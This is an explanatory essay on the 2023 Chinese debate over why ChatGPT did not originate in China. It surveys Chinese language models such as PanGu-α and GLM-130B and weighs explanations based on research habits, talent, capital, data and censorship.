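# Why didn't ChatGPT come from China? The 2023 debate and its later answers

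## What China had built before ChatGPT appeared

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It answers questions, drafts text and finds faults in computer code, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI did not offer the service in China, but Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese developers had built ways around this. Chinese journalists, investors and researchers began to ask 为什么中国没有出ChatGPT, "why didn't ChatGPT come from China?" Their answers in 2023 included research habits, impatient investors, censorship and a lack of chips. From 2024, the success of two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Qwen, led people to revisit the question.

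An early version of the question is the title of a 2022 blog post, *What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?*, which pointed first to the smaller market open to Chinese companies. In February 2023, Li Yuan's New York Times column *Why China Didn’t Invent ChatGPT* described Chinese technology entrepreneurs as "shocked and demoralized", many of them having only just concluded that China lagged far behind. Ben Jiang of the South China Morning Post also found people puzzled over why the country seemed so unprepared.

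Much of the shock came from what the government had promised. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. China was to be level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, in *Full Translation*). In 2018 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China must occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology, as Pan recalled in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago*. For a while the results seemed to justify this confidence. Chinese researchers published about as many AI papers as Americans did, or more, and Chinese firms did better than American ones at facial recognition.

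In the same document, the State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. Natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, comes last in the document's list of eight key technologies, after swarm intelligence and unmanned vehicles, though the passage on basic theory gives language understanding a larger role. It would be unfair to make much of this order, since the first GPT model was still a year away.

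### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The usual rough measure of its size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers run a huge body of general text through the network. For each token (a word or part of a word), the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Training maximises the sum of log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) over all positions n, where p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) is the probability the network assigns to token xₙ given the tokens before it.

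OpenAI's GPT models learn in this left-to-right way. BERT, which Google published in 2018, the same year as the first GPT, learns by filling in hidden words and can use the text on both sides of the gap. That suits tasks such as classifying a document or finding an answer in a passage. Developers mostly adapted BERT to one such task at a time, with labelled examples, and used the first GPT in much the same way. The GPT family stood out when OpenAI made it bigger. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could handle many tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt, or none, with no retraining for each. In *PanGu-α*, the report on a Chinese model of the same type, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) called this revolutionary for applications.

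GPT-3 was still awkward to use. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks, as OpenAI's own researchers, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out in March 2022. They hired 40 contractors and retrained GPT-3 in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
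2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. From rankings on 33,000 prompts the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer.
3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the parameters towards answers with higher scores.

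This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out early versions through OpenAI's programming interface. At first the contractors had to write prompts themselves, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions. So a laboratory that already had users had an advantage in this kind of training, though it could begin without them.

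ChatGPT followed the same method. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, built on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both user and assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. It then released the chatbot free on the web as a "research preview", more than eight months after the method was made public.

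### Four Chinese models

Chinese laboratories had been building large language models since 2020. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) is the fullest survey in English. The dates and access details in the table below come mainly from that survey. The parameter counts come from the models' own papers, except for Wu Dao 2.0, which has no paper.

| Model | Date | Makers | Parameters | Public access |
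|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab, Peking University, Recurrent AI | 207 billion | None at publication; makers still considering how to give it |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Summer 2021 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and partners | 1.75 trillion, as announced | No public interface to the whole |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | 260 billion | ERNIE series on Baidu's Wenxin platform |
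| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI | 130 billion | Downloadable, with an application form |

Wu Dao 2.0 drew the most attention abroad because its announced size was ten times that of GPT-3, but that figure is misleading. Ding and Xiao found that Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of models for different purposes, including a language model, an image generator and a system that handled both text and pictures. The language model came in two versions, with 11 billion and 198 billion parameters. The larger was a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters for any given input, which makes the parameter count a weaker guide to its ability. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* that they knew of no mixture-of-experts model that had beaten an ordinary, "dense" one. In a June 2023 interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding gave Wu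 Dao 2.0 as his example of Western overestimation, saying that it had no paper or public interface and that nobody talked about it any more. However, he and Xiao listed a "WuDao platform", which presumably offered some of the component models, among the services open to applicants in January 2023.

PanGu-α is better documented. Its makers filtered about 80 terabytes of data down to 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text and trained on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips. They chose GPT-3's left-to-right design less than a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which matters for the later claim that Chinese researchers backed the wrong model family. But Zeng, Ren and colleagues called their models "under-trained" because the error was still falling when they stopped. They had moved half of the chips to other experiments partway through. They tested only the versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters on standard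 language tasks, not the one with 207 billion. PanGu-α is therefore good evidence that a Chinese team could run a training job of this size on Chinese chips, but weak evidence that the resulting model matched GPT-3.

Baidu took another route with *ERNIE 3.0* (2021), a 10-billion-parameter model that combined GPT-style and BERT-style learning and drew on a database of facts as well as plain text. Its successor, Titan, was 26 times as large. Sun and colleagues reported the best results so far on 68 datasets, with the model still in training. Like OpenAI, they had noticed that users could not easily control what GPT-3 wrote. They therefore labelled the training text by genre, topic, keywords, sentiment and length, so that a user could later ask for, say, a positive sports story of 85 words. Other software supplied most of those labels. Titan appeared three months before the InstructGPT paper.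 No person rated its answers, so it learned to match a description of a text but had no direct way to learn which answers readers would find helpful.

The strongest evidence for Chinese ability is GLM-130B, which Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained between 6 May and 3 July 2022 on 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English (*GLM-130B*, 2022). Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, and by that measure GLM-130B (130 billion times 400 billion) took almost exactly as much as GPT-3 (175 billion times 300 billion). It scored 0.9% above GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge in English. It also beat Titan by 24% on seven Chinese tests with half as many parameters, so size is an unreliable way to rank these models.

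GLM-130B even had a little instruction training. About 5% of its training tokens came from 74 existing datasets in the form of instructions, such as "summarise this article". Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had tried something similar. They trained GPT-3 on T0, one of the collections the GLM team drew from, and compared the result with a version that had only imitated the contractors' answers. Raters preferred the T0 version to this baseline 27% of the time, and preferred InstructGPT to it 73% of the time. Training on existing datasets worked much less well than training on real users' requests and people's judgments of the replies.

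All of these comparisons are with GPT-3, which was by then two years old. ChatGPT's base model was newer, and OpenAI did not give its size at the launch. Ding put the Chinese lag behind GPT-3 at one and a half to two years. *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT* (Matsakis, 2023) put the usual lag at one to two years. But it also reported a Microsoft executive's view that the United States was only months ahead and that BAAI was one of three world leaders.

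### Who built the models, and who could use them

Ding and Xiao examined 26 models from 2020 to 2022. They tried to choose the most significant ones by parameter count and computation, read the papers and Chinese online discussion, and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories. The sample is broader than those criteria suggest, since it includes image and video generators and one model with 345 million parameters that needed only a few minutes on a single chip. It shows what Chinese laboratories were trying, and only some of the 26 models are possible forerunners of a chatbot.

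Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Baidu and BAAI appear repeatedly among the builders. The state played a larger part than in the West. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the city of Beijing sponsor BAAI, and provincial governments back Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou and Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen. These laboratories paid for models or supplied computing power, whereas the Chinese government had traditionally funded research through grants. Their involvement is good evidence that some officials already cared about large models before ChatGPT.

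Nearly all of the 26 teams used American chips, and only three stated that they had trained without Nvidia's processors. GLM-130B finished training three months before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Ding and Xiao still saw signs of scarcity. Alibaba, for example, planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days but stopped after 35.

Ding and Xiao also concluded that some Chinese models had matched GPT-3 in computation. They were right, though partly for reasons they didn't give. Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, used about 12% more than GPT-3. Their other example was Titan, for which they cited an estimate of 28 days on 2,048 Nvidia chips. Sun and colleagues had calculated that figure for a model like GPT-3, however, and in the review's own table Titan has less than a seventh of GPT-3's computation. GLM-130B deserves more credit than the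 review gives it. Ding and Xiao list 96 Nvidia chips, but Zeng, Liu and colleagues used 96 servers with eight chips each, or 768 chips.

Public access to the models was limited. When Ding and Xiao tried to get access in January 2023, they found four that the public could use: Yuan 1.0, the WuDao platform, GLM-130B and Baidu's Wenxin. Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B required applicants to describe their background and intended use, probably because the makers feared misuse. Wenxin had no such screening, and it offered both ERNIE and Baidu's PLATO series, which included an 11-billion-parameter dialogue model. A determined user in China could therefore have talked to a Chinese language model before ChatGPT existed.

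### Three things China might have lacked

ChatGPT combined a large pretrained model, training to follow instructions, and a web page where anyone could try it. A Chinese laboratory could have fallen short on any of the three.

China clearly had large pretrained models. GLM-130B reached the level of GPT-3 two years late, and how far it was behind GPT-3.5 remains uncertain.

The record contains the least evidence of Chinese work on training with human feedback. Ding saw nothing like InstructGPT among the 26 models and knew of no Chinese paper that applied RLHF to a large language model, though he said he might have missed one. Cost is an unlikely reason, since a company that can run 2,048 processors can also hire 40 contractors. Ding suspected that the method takes practical engineering knowledge that readers cannot get from the paper. A laboratory would also have had to think the effort worthwhile.

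As for public release, China had developer platforms and application forms, and no free chat page that drew a mass audience.

The explanations offered in 2023 apply to different stages of developing and releasing a chatbot. A shortage of chips or of good Chinese text would mainly hold back pretraining. Research habits, and the talent and money that go with them, could explain why laboratories were slow to follow GPT-3 and did not pursue training with human feedback. Censorship most directly affects release, since a company with a working chatbot might still judge it too risky to open to everyone.

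## The first answers: research habits, talent and money

Most people in China did not ask the question at first. In early December 2022 Chinese accounts mostly translated posts from Twitter, while a few scholars on the question-and-answer site Zhihu began to ask how their field had missed this. Interest fell after a week, then surged in February 2023, after the Lunar New Year holiday had ended and Microsoft and Google had announced their own chatbots. This chronology comes from an unsigned essay that the overseas Chinese site Wenxuecity carried on 9 February. Its author thought the Chinese public paid attention when Microsoft got involved because people already knew the company. In *ChatGPT能让TMT投资“借尸还魂”吗?* (Can ChatGPT bring technology investing back from the dead?), Liu admitted that he or she had expected the chatbot to fade as quickly as the metaverse.

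After that, explanations came quickly. Beijing's city government promised support for Chinese rivals to ChatGPT on 13 February, Li Yuan's column appeared in The New York Times on 17 February, and science ministry officials took a question about ChatGPT on 24 February.

English-language readers followed much of this through newsletters. ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT*, a set of translated interviews from December, recorded specialists' first reactions, which were more about opportunity than failure. Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, argued that China needed its own large models because OpenAI gave outsiders access only to an interface, not to the model itself. By 21 February the mood was darker. Irene Zhang (2023), in *China's ChatGPT Fever*, translated a widely read attack on the Chinese internet industry for the same newsletter. Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and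 Baidu's upcoming alternative* was more optimistic and included several professors who thought Baidu was well placed to catch up. Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI translated a Chinese video of 17 March, 差评君's *We got access to Ernie Bot!* (2023), which tested Baidu's answer to ChatGPT.

### Research habits

The most detailed account of the research-habits explanation is in a section of the 9 February essay headed "How did we miss the GPT feast?" Its author claimed that Chinese researchers working on language took models such as BERT and adapted them to one task at a time. Universities used them to climb leaderboards and publish papers, and companies used them to build bots for customer service, news writing and role-playing. The author said almost nobody studied large language models as a possible route to general intelligence, or worked on scaling models up and training them to follow people's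 wishes, the two things that made GPT different. Meanwhile, computer vision was the best-funded part of Chinese AI, and its researchers were busy with pictures and self-driving cars.

The author also described an information problem. To see how far OpenAI had got, a team needed people who could read the research papers, people who had tried the models through OpenAI's interface, and people who watched what Silicon Valley was building with them. The author guessed that one person in 100,000 could read the papers and that one in 1,000 of those had tried the interface. That would leave about 14 people in a country of 1.4 billion, which is hard to believe when several Chinese laboratories had already built models the size of GPT-3. But the point about access does not depend on these numbers. OpenAI opened the GPT-3 interface to the general public in November 2021, but not in China. By contrast,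 anyone could download the image generator Stable Diffusion from August 2022. For a while, "AI-generated content" in China meant pictures, and people paid even less attention to language models.

The BERT habit was real, but researchers in the United States shared it, and some Chinese laboratories had broken with it well before ChatGPT. Quanta Magazine (2025), in an oral history of the field, described a "flurry of 'BERTology'" after October 2018, with researchers everywhere scrambling to outdo one another on benchmarks. GPT was then the lesser-known model. The essay's main example, Andrej Karpathy, is not Chinese either. He ran AI for Tesla's driver-assistance system and had been very interested in language models, yet he overlooked the power of making them bigger. In China, Huawei and its partners had already built PanGu-α on GPT's design by April 2021.

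Benchmark-chasing may better explain why nobody copied InstructGPT, OpenAI's March 2022 model trained on people's ratings of its answers. Huang Minlie told interviewers that InstructGPT looked unimpressive on academic benchmarks and might even be a step backwards. He was impressed by the data from real users. A laboratory that judged its work by leaderboard scores would have had little reason to hire contractors to rate answers. But Western laboratories used the same leaderboards, so this too is a better explanation of why most places did not make ChatGPT than of why China did not.

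The essay also complains about closed borders. China's pandemic restrictions lasted three years, almost exactly the period in which OpenAI went from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. Researchers could not travel to conferences, and the author guessed that many skipped the online sessions too. In *Beware of the Widening Gap in the AI Field*, Zhao Hejuan, founder of the technology outlet TMTPost, wrote on 10 February that most of the Chinese public had missed two great advances, ChatGPT and AlphaFold2 (DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins), while arguing about Covid. She wrote that success in facial recognition had led people to think China was level or even ahead, which she called "just an illusion".

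Chinese researchers could still read OpenAI's papers while the borders were closed. Zhang Cheng, who heads a department at Fudan University's management school, told the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao that he had seen the InstructGPT paper in March 2022 and that its diagram was almost the same as the one OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. Isolation could have mattered only if the paper left out things that researchers learn by talking to people who have done the work. Jeffrey Ding suspected that this was true of human-feedback training, which makes the border argument plausible. But nobody in the debate named a Chinese team that had tried the method and failed because it couldn't talk to researchers abroad.

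The December 2022 post *What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?* blamed a different habit, which it called "architectural superstition". Engineers in Chinese companies treated papers from Google or Microsoft as scripture and ignored the same idea when a colleague proposed it. Anyone with a new design had to say which customer could use it, how much money it would make, and why nobody else had thought of it. A project like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, might never have won approval. This explains well why a Chinese company would not go first, but it is a poor explanation for the eight months after March 2022, when a company that liked to copy famous American papers had one to copy.

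### Talent

Zhang Zhihua (2023) gave the fullest statement of the talent explanation in *关于我国人工智能发展现状的分析和建议* (An analysis of the state of AI in China, with recommendations), published by the mathematics faculty at Peking University. He reviewed algorithms, computing power, engineering, data and markets. In his view, China had the market and enough people to clean and label data, but it lacked chips and could not fix that soon. He thought the main problem was that very few people had mastered both algorithms and the engineering needed to make them work at scale.

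He gave reasons that are more specific than the usual complaint about creativity:

- China was strong in computer vision because a picture is the same everywhere. Language is not, so researchers could not simply carry over methods developed for English.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, needs a good grounding in probability. Chinese universities, he wrote, could basically not offer a high-level course in it.
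- Universities kept computer science and statistics apart because the two disciplines competed for resources, and many of the statistics departments were in finance and teacher-training institutions.
- A student can learn algorithms alone, but can only learn large-scale engineering on large machines, which most people had no way to use.

The point about reinforcement learning fits the record well. Human-feedback training uses it, and there is less sign of Chinese work on this before 2023 than on any other part of ChatGPT's recipe. Zhang regarded ChatGPT as a great success for reinforcement learning in language. He was writing from experience and gave no counts of courses or graduates.

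People in industry described the same shortage. Xia Ling, a partner at the investment firm Ming Capital (明势资本), told Liu that few people in Chinese AI could balance cost, scale and efficiency as an engineer must, and that this was the real difficulty, rather than money. Academics, Xia said, aim for the best result on a single measure, such as the largest number of parameters. Wu Dao 2.0, with its misleading headline parameter count, is the obvious example. Ji Yichao, who had built a search engine based on machine learning, guessed that engineering accounted for as much as 60% of ChatGPT's success.

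In a May 2023 interview with the Global Times, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said he wanted to ask OpenAI how it had turned GPT-3 into GPT-3.5 with only about 100,000 questions (Zhang and Yang, *发展人工智能,中美各有什么“长短板”?*, or "What are China's and America's strengths and weaknesses in AI?"). He had heard that many companies had tried several million and still got mediocre results. His figure for OpenAI is about right, since the three steps of InstructGPT used some 77,000 prompts in total. If Zhou's information was good, these companies had the published method and plenty of data but were still missing something, as Zhang's explanation would predict.

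The available head-counts don't measure how many people in China could have run a project like ChatGPT. The think tank MacroPolo, whose work Matsakis cited in February 2023, found that China produced around 30% of leading AI researchers and that most of them went on to live, work and study in the United States. This suggests that keeping researchers was at least as much of a problem for China as producing them. Ding counted about 100 Chinese universities with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, against about 400 American ones. He used this count to judge how widely a country could adapt existing models, which takes less skill than building one. Running a project like ChatGPT may also take only a small number of people. Ding Lei, who had founded a data science platform at the American company PayPal, told the Global Times that China had no fewer AI specialists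 than the United States. He pointed out that the image generator Midjourney came from a company of 11 people, eight of whom worked on research and development.

### Money

One of several complaints about money came from Liang Zheng, a technology policy researcher at Tsinghua, who said in March 2023 that Chinese companies spent too little on basic research and that none of them was going "from 0 to 1". The phrase is Chinese shorthand for making something new rather than improving or applying what exists. Jiang picked it up from the Economic Observer in *China’s ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*, and Huang (2025) was still using it two and a half years later in *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*.

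ChatGPT is an odd example of going from 0 to 1, though. Google had invented the transformer, the type of network that ChatGPT uses, and OpenAI had already published the training method. Zhang Cheng of Fudan even denied that ChatGPT was an original technology. OpenAI's contribution was to spend heavily on a known design before anyone could be sure that the investment would pay off. Liang's complaint is stronger if "fundamental research" includes such risky investments.

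In the article that Irene Zhang translated, Xiao Fang, a reporter for the business outlet Jiemian, blamed both poor Chinese web content and involution (内卷), the Chinese term for increasingly fierce competition over the same market that yields no overall gain. Chinese internet companies had grown by finding new uses for the mobile phone in a country with few credit cards and little older infrastructure to compete with. When they ran out of new uses, they moved into one another's markets. Tencent went into short video, the video app Douyin into shopping and takeaway food, the map service Amap into taxis, and all of them into consumer loans. Xiao argued that even a company that wanted to do research had to join in or lose ground, so graduates of the best universities spent their days finding ways to keep users on an app.

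Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, noted in the translation that an early Facebook employee had made the same complaint about Silicon Valley. The difference may be that the United States also had a few laboratories outside that competition. Ding argued in June 2023 that OpenAI and DeepMind did not have to meet commercial targets, while the laboratories of Alibaba and Tencent did, so Chinese laboratories could put serious resources into something like GPT-3 only after someone else had shown that it worked. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment similarly told Matsakis that Chinese companies were "more constrained by the profit motive".

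This fits what the laboratories did. Despite competition, Alibaba and Huawei had enough money to start training very large models. But Huawei and its partners stopped training PanGu-α early, and Alibaba did the same with PLUG. Chip shortages may be part of the reason, but an organisation convinced that scaling was worthwhile would probably have finished at least one of these runs.

Ji Yichao described to Liu another difficulty for smaller AI companies. Their business customers wanted customised systems on their own premises from the first day. The companies became contractors, with their engineers tied up in individual projects, and lost the chance to follow developments elsewhere. This made it harder for them to notice that one general model might replace all the custom ones.

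The December post also cites market size. A company that sells across Europe and America spreads its development costs over more revenue, so it can pay higher salaries and keep a research department that earns nothing for years. OpenAI did not fund itself from such revenue, but Microsoft had it and put billions into OpenAI. Market size helps explain what companies could afford over a decade, but it explains little about a project as cheap as this one. Ji estimated that a full training run at GPT-3's scale cost about $4 million, but warned that nobody gets it right the first time and that serving users is also very expensive.

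Events in early 2023 are the best test of whether capital was scarce. In February Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced that he was putting $50 million of his own money into a Chinese ChatGPT, enough for a dozen runs on Ji's estimate. A month later his start-up bought OneFlow, a machine learning company, according to Caixin's *Chinese Internet Giants, AI Startups Rush to Jump on ChatGPT Bandwagon* (2023). By then investors were competing to give Wang more. One told Liu that venture firms were "taking a number", meaning they could say how much they wanted to invest but not learn what share of the company it would buy. Commitments passed $300 million. A vice-president of BAAI, the laboratory behind Wu Dao, left to join Wang.

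Wang's case shows that a great deal of capital was available within weeks of a proven success. It doesn't show that an unknown researcher could have raised money, because Wang was famous and rich, and the money had only been committed, not paid. Mi Lei, whose firm CAS Star invested early in Zhipu AI, in 2019, said that few people had believed in large models before ChatGPT took off. He wanted more "patient capital", and compared Chinese founders to martial arts students who learn two small moves and then leave the mountain to chop wood. His own investment was an exception, and Zhipu went on to help build GLM-130B, the strongest Chinese model of 2022. China was short of people willing to fund an unproven idea for years. Zhou Hongyi's other question for OpenAI was why its founders had kept going when the market showed so little interest in GPT-1 and GPT-2.

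Bao Yungang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences thought a major reason for OpenAI's success was its change in 2019 from a non-profit to a company whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. But Sheehan stressed its non-profit origins. The two explanations are compatible, because OpenAI had some years free of commercial pressure and then a way to raise very large sums. A Chinese team in 2019 would have struggled to get either.

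### What the government said

In a white paper of 13 February, Beijing's city government promised to "support leading enterprises in creating large models comparable to ChatGPT". The city also opened 15,880 public datasets to AI companies. On 24 February Chen Jiachang, a director-general at the Ministry of Science and Technology, answered a Reuters question with a long list of what the state had already done, including 18 pilot zones for AI and diagnostic software in more than 27,000 local clinics. His list did not explain why China had not made a chatbot like ChatGPT.

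His minister, Wang Zhigang, came closer on 5 March. He said that everyone can build an engine, but the quality differs, and that football is all dribbling and shooting, but it is hard to play as well as Lionel Messi. He added that it remained to be seen whether China could match OpenAI's results. Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023) has the fullest account of these remarks, and the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT-like artificial intelligence is ‘difficult to achieve’, China’s tech minister says* (2023) reported them in English. Wang was fairly candid in admitting a gap, and he attributed it to execution rather than secret knowledge, much as Zhang Zhihua would a month later.

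In the same session, Wang said that basic research often fails and that China should tolerate failure and encourage people to work for years without recognition. This remedy fits Liang Zheng's diagnosis. But Beijing first offered datasets, which a government can provide much more easily than tolerance of failure.

### Was it a fair question?

Some people thought the discussion started from a mistake. Bao pointed out that one could equally ask why Stanford or MIT had not produced ChatGPT. Ding Lei said OpenAI was rare even in the United States, where DeepMind was the only other well-known company he could name that truly concentrated on general AI. Google had the researchers and the money but did not build it first either. Ding Lei blamed its organisation, saying that large companies split work among departments, as on a chicken farm, whereas training a GPT model is like raising a child and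 needs the same few people throughout.

Li Di, chief executive of the Chinese chatbot company Xiaoice, had said something similar in December. He said OpenAI was different because it had spent years concentrating on large language models, and that others could replicate the experience it had built up. He also found the excitement overblown and doubted that ChatGPT would have an immediate commercial impact. He was wrong about the commercial impact, and as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral observer.

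Wen Hui Bao sorted Chinese opinion into two camps on 26 February. One saw ChatGPT as a technological leap well beyond Chinese work. The other thought it was overrated, since Chinese companies had all the underlying technology themselves. In support of the second camp, the newspaper could cite Baidu's PLATO dialogue model and an Alibaba model with 10 trillion parameters. Zhang Cheng's remark about the March 2022 paper also supports that camp, but if the technology was public and Chinese companies had the components, their failure to combine them is harder to excuse.

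Bao's objection is right about who came first, because only one organisation made ChatGPT and a single event is weak evidence about national character. An explanation that applies equally to Google and Stanford, as the BERT habit does, cannot be what set China apart. The objection is weaker on the question of who could follow. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, was already testing a competitor. Baidu released Ernie Bot in March, only weeks behind Google by date. But industry insiders told TMTPost, for *Besieging ChatGPT*, that Chinese models were at about the level of GPT-3 or below, and Zhou put them roughly two years behind the leading American models. That is close to the lag Ding had found for GPT-3. Explanations based on habits, talent and money need to account for this lag more than for the absence of a Chinese ChatGPT.

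## The outside limits: data, censorship and chips

Other explanations offered in 2023 pointed to limits outside the laboratories: the quality of Chinese text on the internet, the censorship system, and the American export controls of October 2022. Laboratories can change their research habits and investors can become more patient, but no Chinese laboratory could remove these limits by itself.

### Data

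A language model needs good writing to learn from, and China's huge stores of data were largely records of what people bought and watched. Before ChatGPT, many people counted data among China's strengths. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee expected China to win by applying AI to this data. Stephen Roach, who taught a course on China at Yale, recalled in Project Syndicate in May 2023 that the book had enthralled his students.

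Xiao Fang, the Jiemian reporter who blamed cut-throat competition, also thought good Chinese writing was scarce online. In Irene Zhang's translation, Xiao complains that internet companies filled the web with material meant to kill time and put too few books and too little literature online. Each platform also walled off its content to keep its users. Even standard contracts were behind paywalls, so Xiao doubted that a Chinese chatbot could learn to write an email. Xiao cited a Peking University professor's figures showing that, as of 2021, English accounted for 60.4% of the world's top ten million websites and Chinese for only 1.4%, although the two languages had similar numbers of users.

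The Financial Times made a similar argument that week, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Vignettes of quality data impoverishment in the world of PRC AI*. Analysts told the newspaper that PLATO, Baidu's earlier dialogue model, could not even give the birthday of Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma.

The website figures are a poor measure of usable text. Wenxuecity (2024) traced them, and several similar claims, to the monitoring firm W3Techs, which runs language-recognition software on the home pages of the ten million most visited sites and counts one language per site. An encyclopedia with a million articles therefore counts the same as a restaurant's site, and text inside phone apps isn't counted. Daniel Pimienta and two colleagues described these problems in *The method behind the unprecedented production of indicators* (2023) and estimated that English and Chinese each made up about 20%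 of web content in August 2022. W3Techs' figures at the time were 61.4% for English and 1.7% for Chinese.

They also infer their estimate rather than counting text. They start from the number of people online who speak each language, assume that content roughly follows demand, and adjust for factors such as traffic and online shopping. This method is almost certain to give Chinese a large share. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, and neither shows how much good text a laboratory could collect.

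The data that laboratories collected is better evidence. Huawei and its partners gathered 80 terabytes for PanGu-α and kept 1.1, or about 1.4%. OpenAI kept a similar share for GPT-3, cutting 45 terabytes of web text to 570 gigabytes, or about 1.3%, so Huawei's low figure does not by itself support Xiao. The filters and file formats differed, so the match is partly luck, but it gives no sign that the Chinese web contained unusually little worth keeping.

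The best reply to Xiao is that ChatGPT wrote good Chinese after OpenAI had trained its predecessor, GPT-3, on very little. *Beyond English* (2025) puts English at 92.64% of GPT-3's training text and Chinese at 0.099%, which is 194 million words, or perhaps 2,000 books, and less than a fifteenth of the French. The Tsinghua team trained GLM-130B on about 200 billion Chinese tokens, roughly a thousand times as much. *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021) notes that the GPT-3 shares are word counts. Software can easily undercount words in a language written without spaces, but even a tenfold undercount would leave GLM-130B with about a hundred times more Chinese than GPT-3. *All Languages Matter* (2023) raises a more serious caveat, which is that OpenAI never published the mix of training data for ChatGPT. Its base model was newer than GPT-3 and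 may have had more Chinese.

OpenAI's instruction training data was also more than 96% English. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that the models had nonetheless learned to follow instructions in other languages, and added, "We still don't know why." Three days later, a fake notice that Hangzhou would end its licence-plate driving restrictions spread among the city's residents. ChatGPT had written it in official Chinese good enough to fool many of them. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) studied conversations that users had chosen to share and found that simplified Chinese was the second most common language, at about 6%, although OpenAI did not offer the service in mainland China.

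If skill carries over between languages like this, Chinese laboratories short of good Chinese text could have trained on English text, and some did. Half of GLM-130B's training text was English, and the Financial Times reported that Baidu had trained Ernie partly on English text from Wikipedia and Reddit.

Chinese text still matters for knowledge of China. *E-EVAL* (2024) tested models on questions from Chinese primary, middle and high schools. Alibaba's Qwen-72B-Chat averaged 88.8% and ChatGPT 54.6%, and even some Chinese models with around 7 billion parameters beat ChatGPT. *E-EVAL* attributes these results to the Chinese models' rich, high-quality Chinese training text but did not test that explanation, and the developers may instead have trained on more exam questions. If the explanation is right, developers who looked for good Chinese text could find it, and Xiao's complaint explains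 little about 2022.

### Can a censored company build a strong model?

Li Yuan made the broadest argument about politics in a New York Times column of 17 February 2023. In the 1990s, Yuan wrote, the Chinese government largely ignored the internet industry because it did not understand it, which left room for private companies with foreign investors to grow. More recently, the state had punished leading firms and entrepreneurs and taken small stakes and board seats in some companies. A joke was going round that China had to teach machines not to speak as well as to speak. Even Duolingo, a language-learning app, disappeared from Chinese app stores for almost a year while it tightened its content controls.

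Yuan relied mainly on Xu Chenggang, an economist at Stanford, who argued that no important technology can be separated from the system in which people develop it. In Xu's view, people innovate when they follow their own interests and think freely. Xu cited Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, as the kind of product that Chinese companies might no longer be able to create: "Once the open environment is gone, it will be challenging to create such products."

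This argument is about the future, and Douyin is an awkward example for explaining the past, because a Chinese company created it under censorship. The clampdown on technology companies began in late 2020, early enough to be a possible cause, but Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu all trained their largest language models during it, in 2021. The clampdown may have made them more cautious about what to do with the models.

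According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, Xu also made the more easily checked prediction that Chinese models were unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT" because of censorship. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* makes a more cautious argument about institutions. It argues that an industrial revolution needs a long series of innovations that build on one another, which the Soviet Union could not keep up. A single excellent Chinese chatbot would refute Xu's prediction, but it would not show that China can sustain such a series.

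People often conflated the claim that censorship stops companies from building a strong model with the claim that a company could build one but would be afraid to release it.

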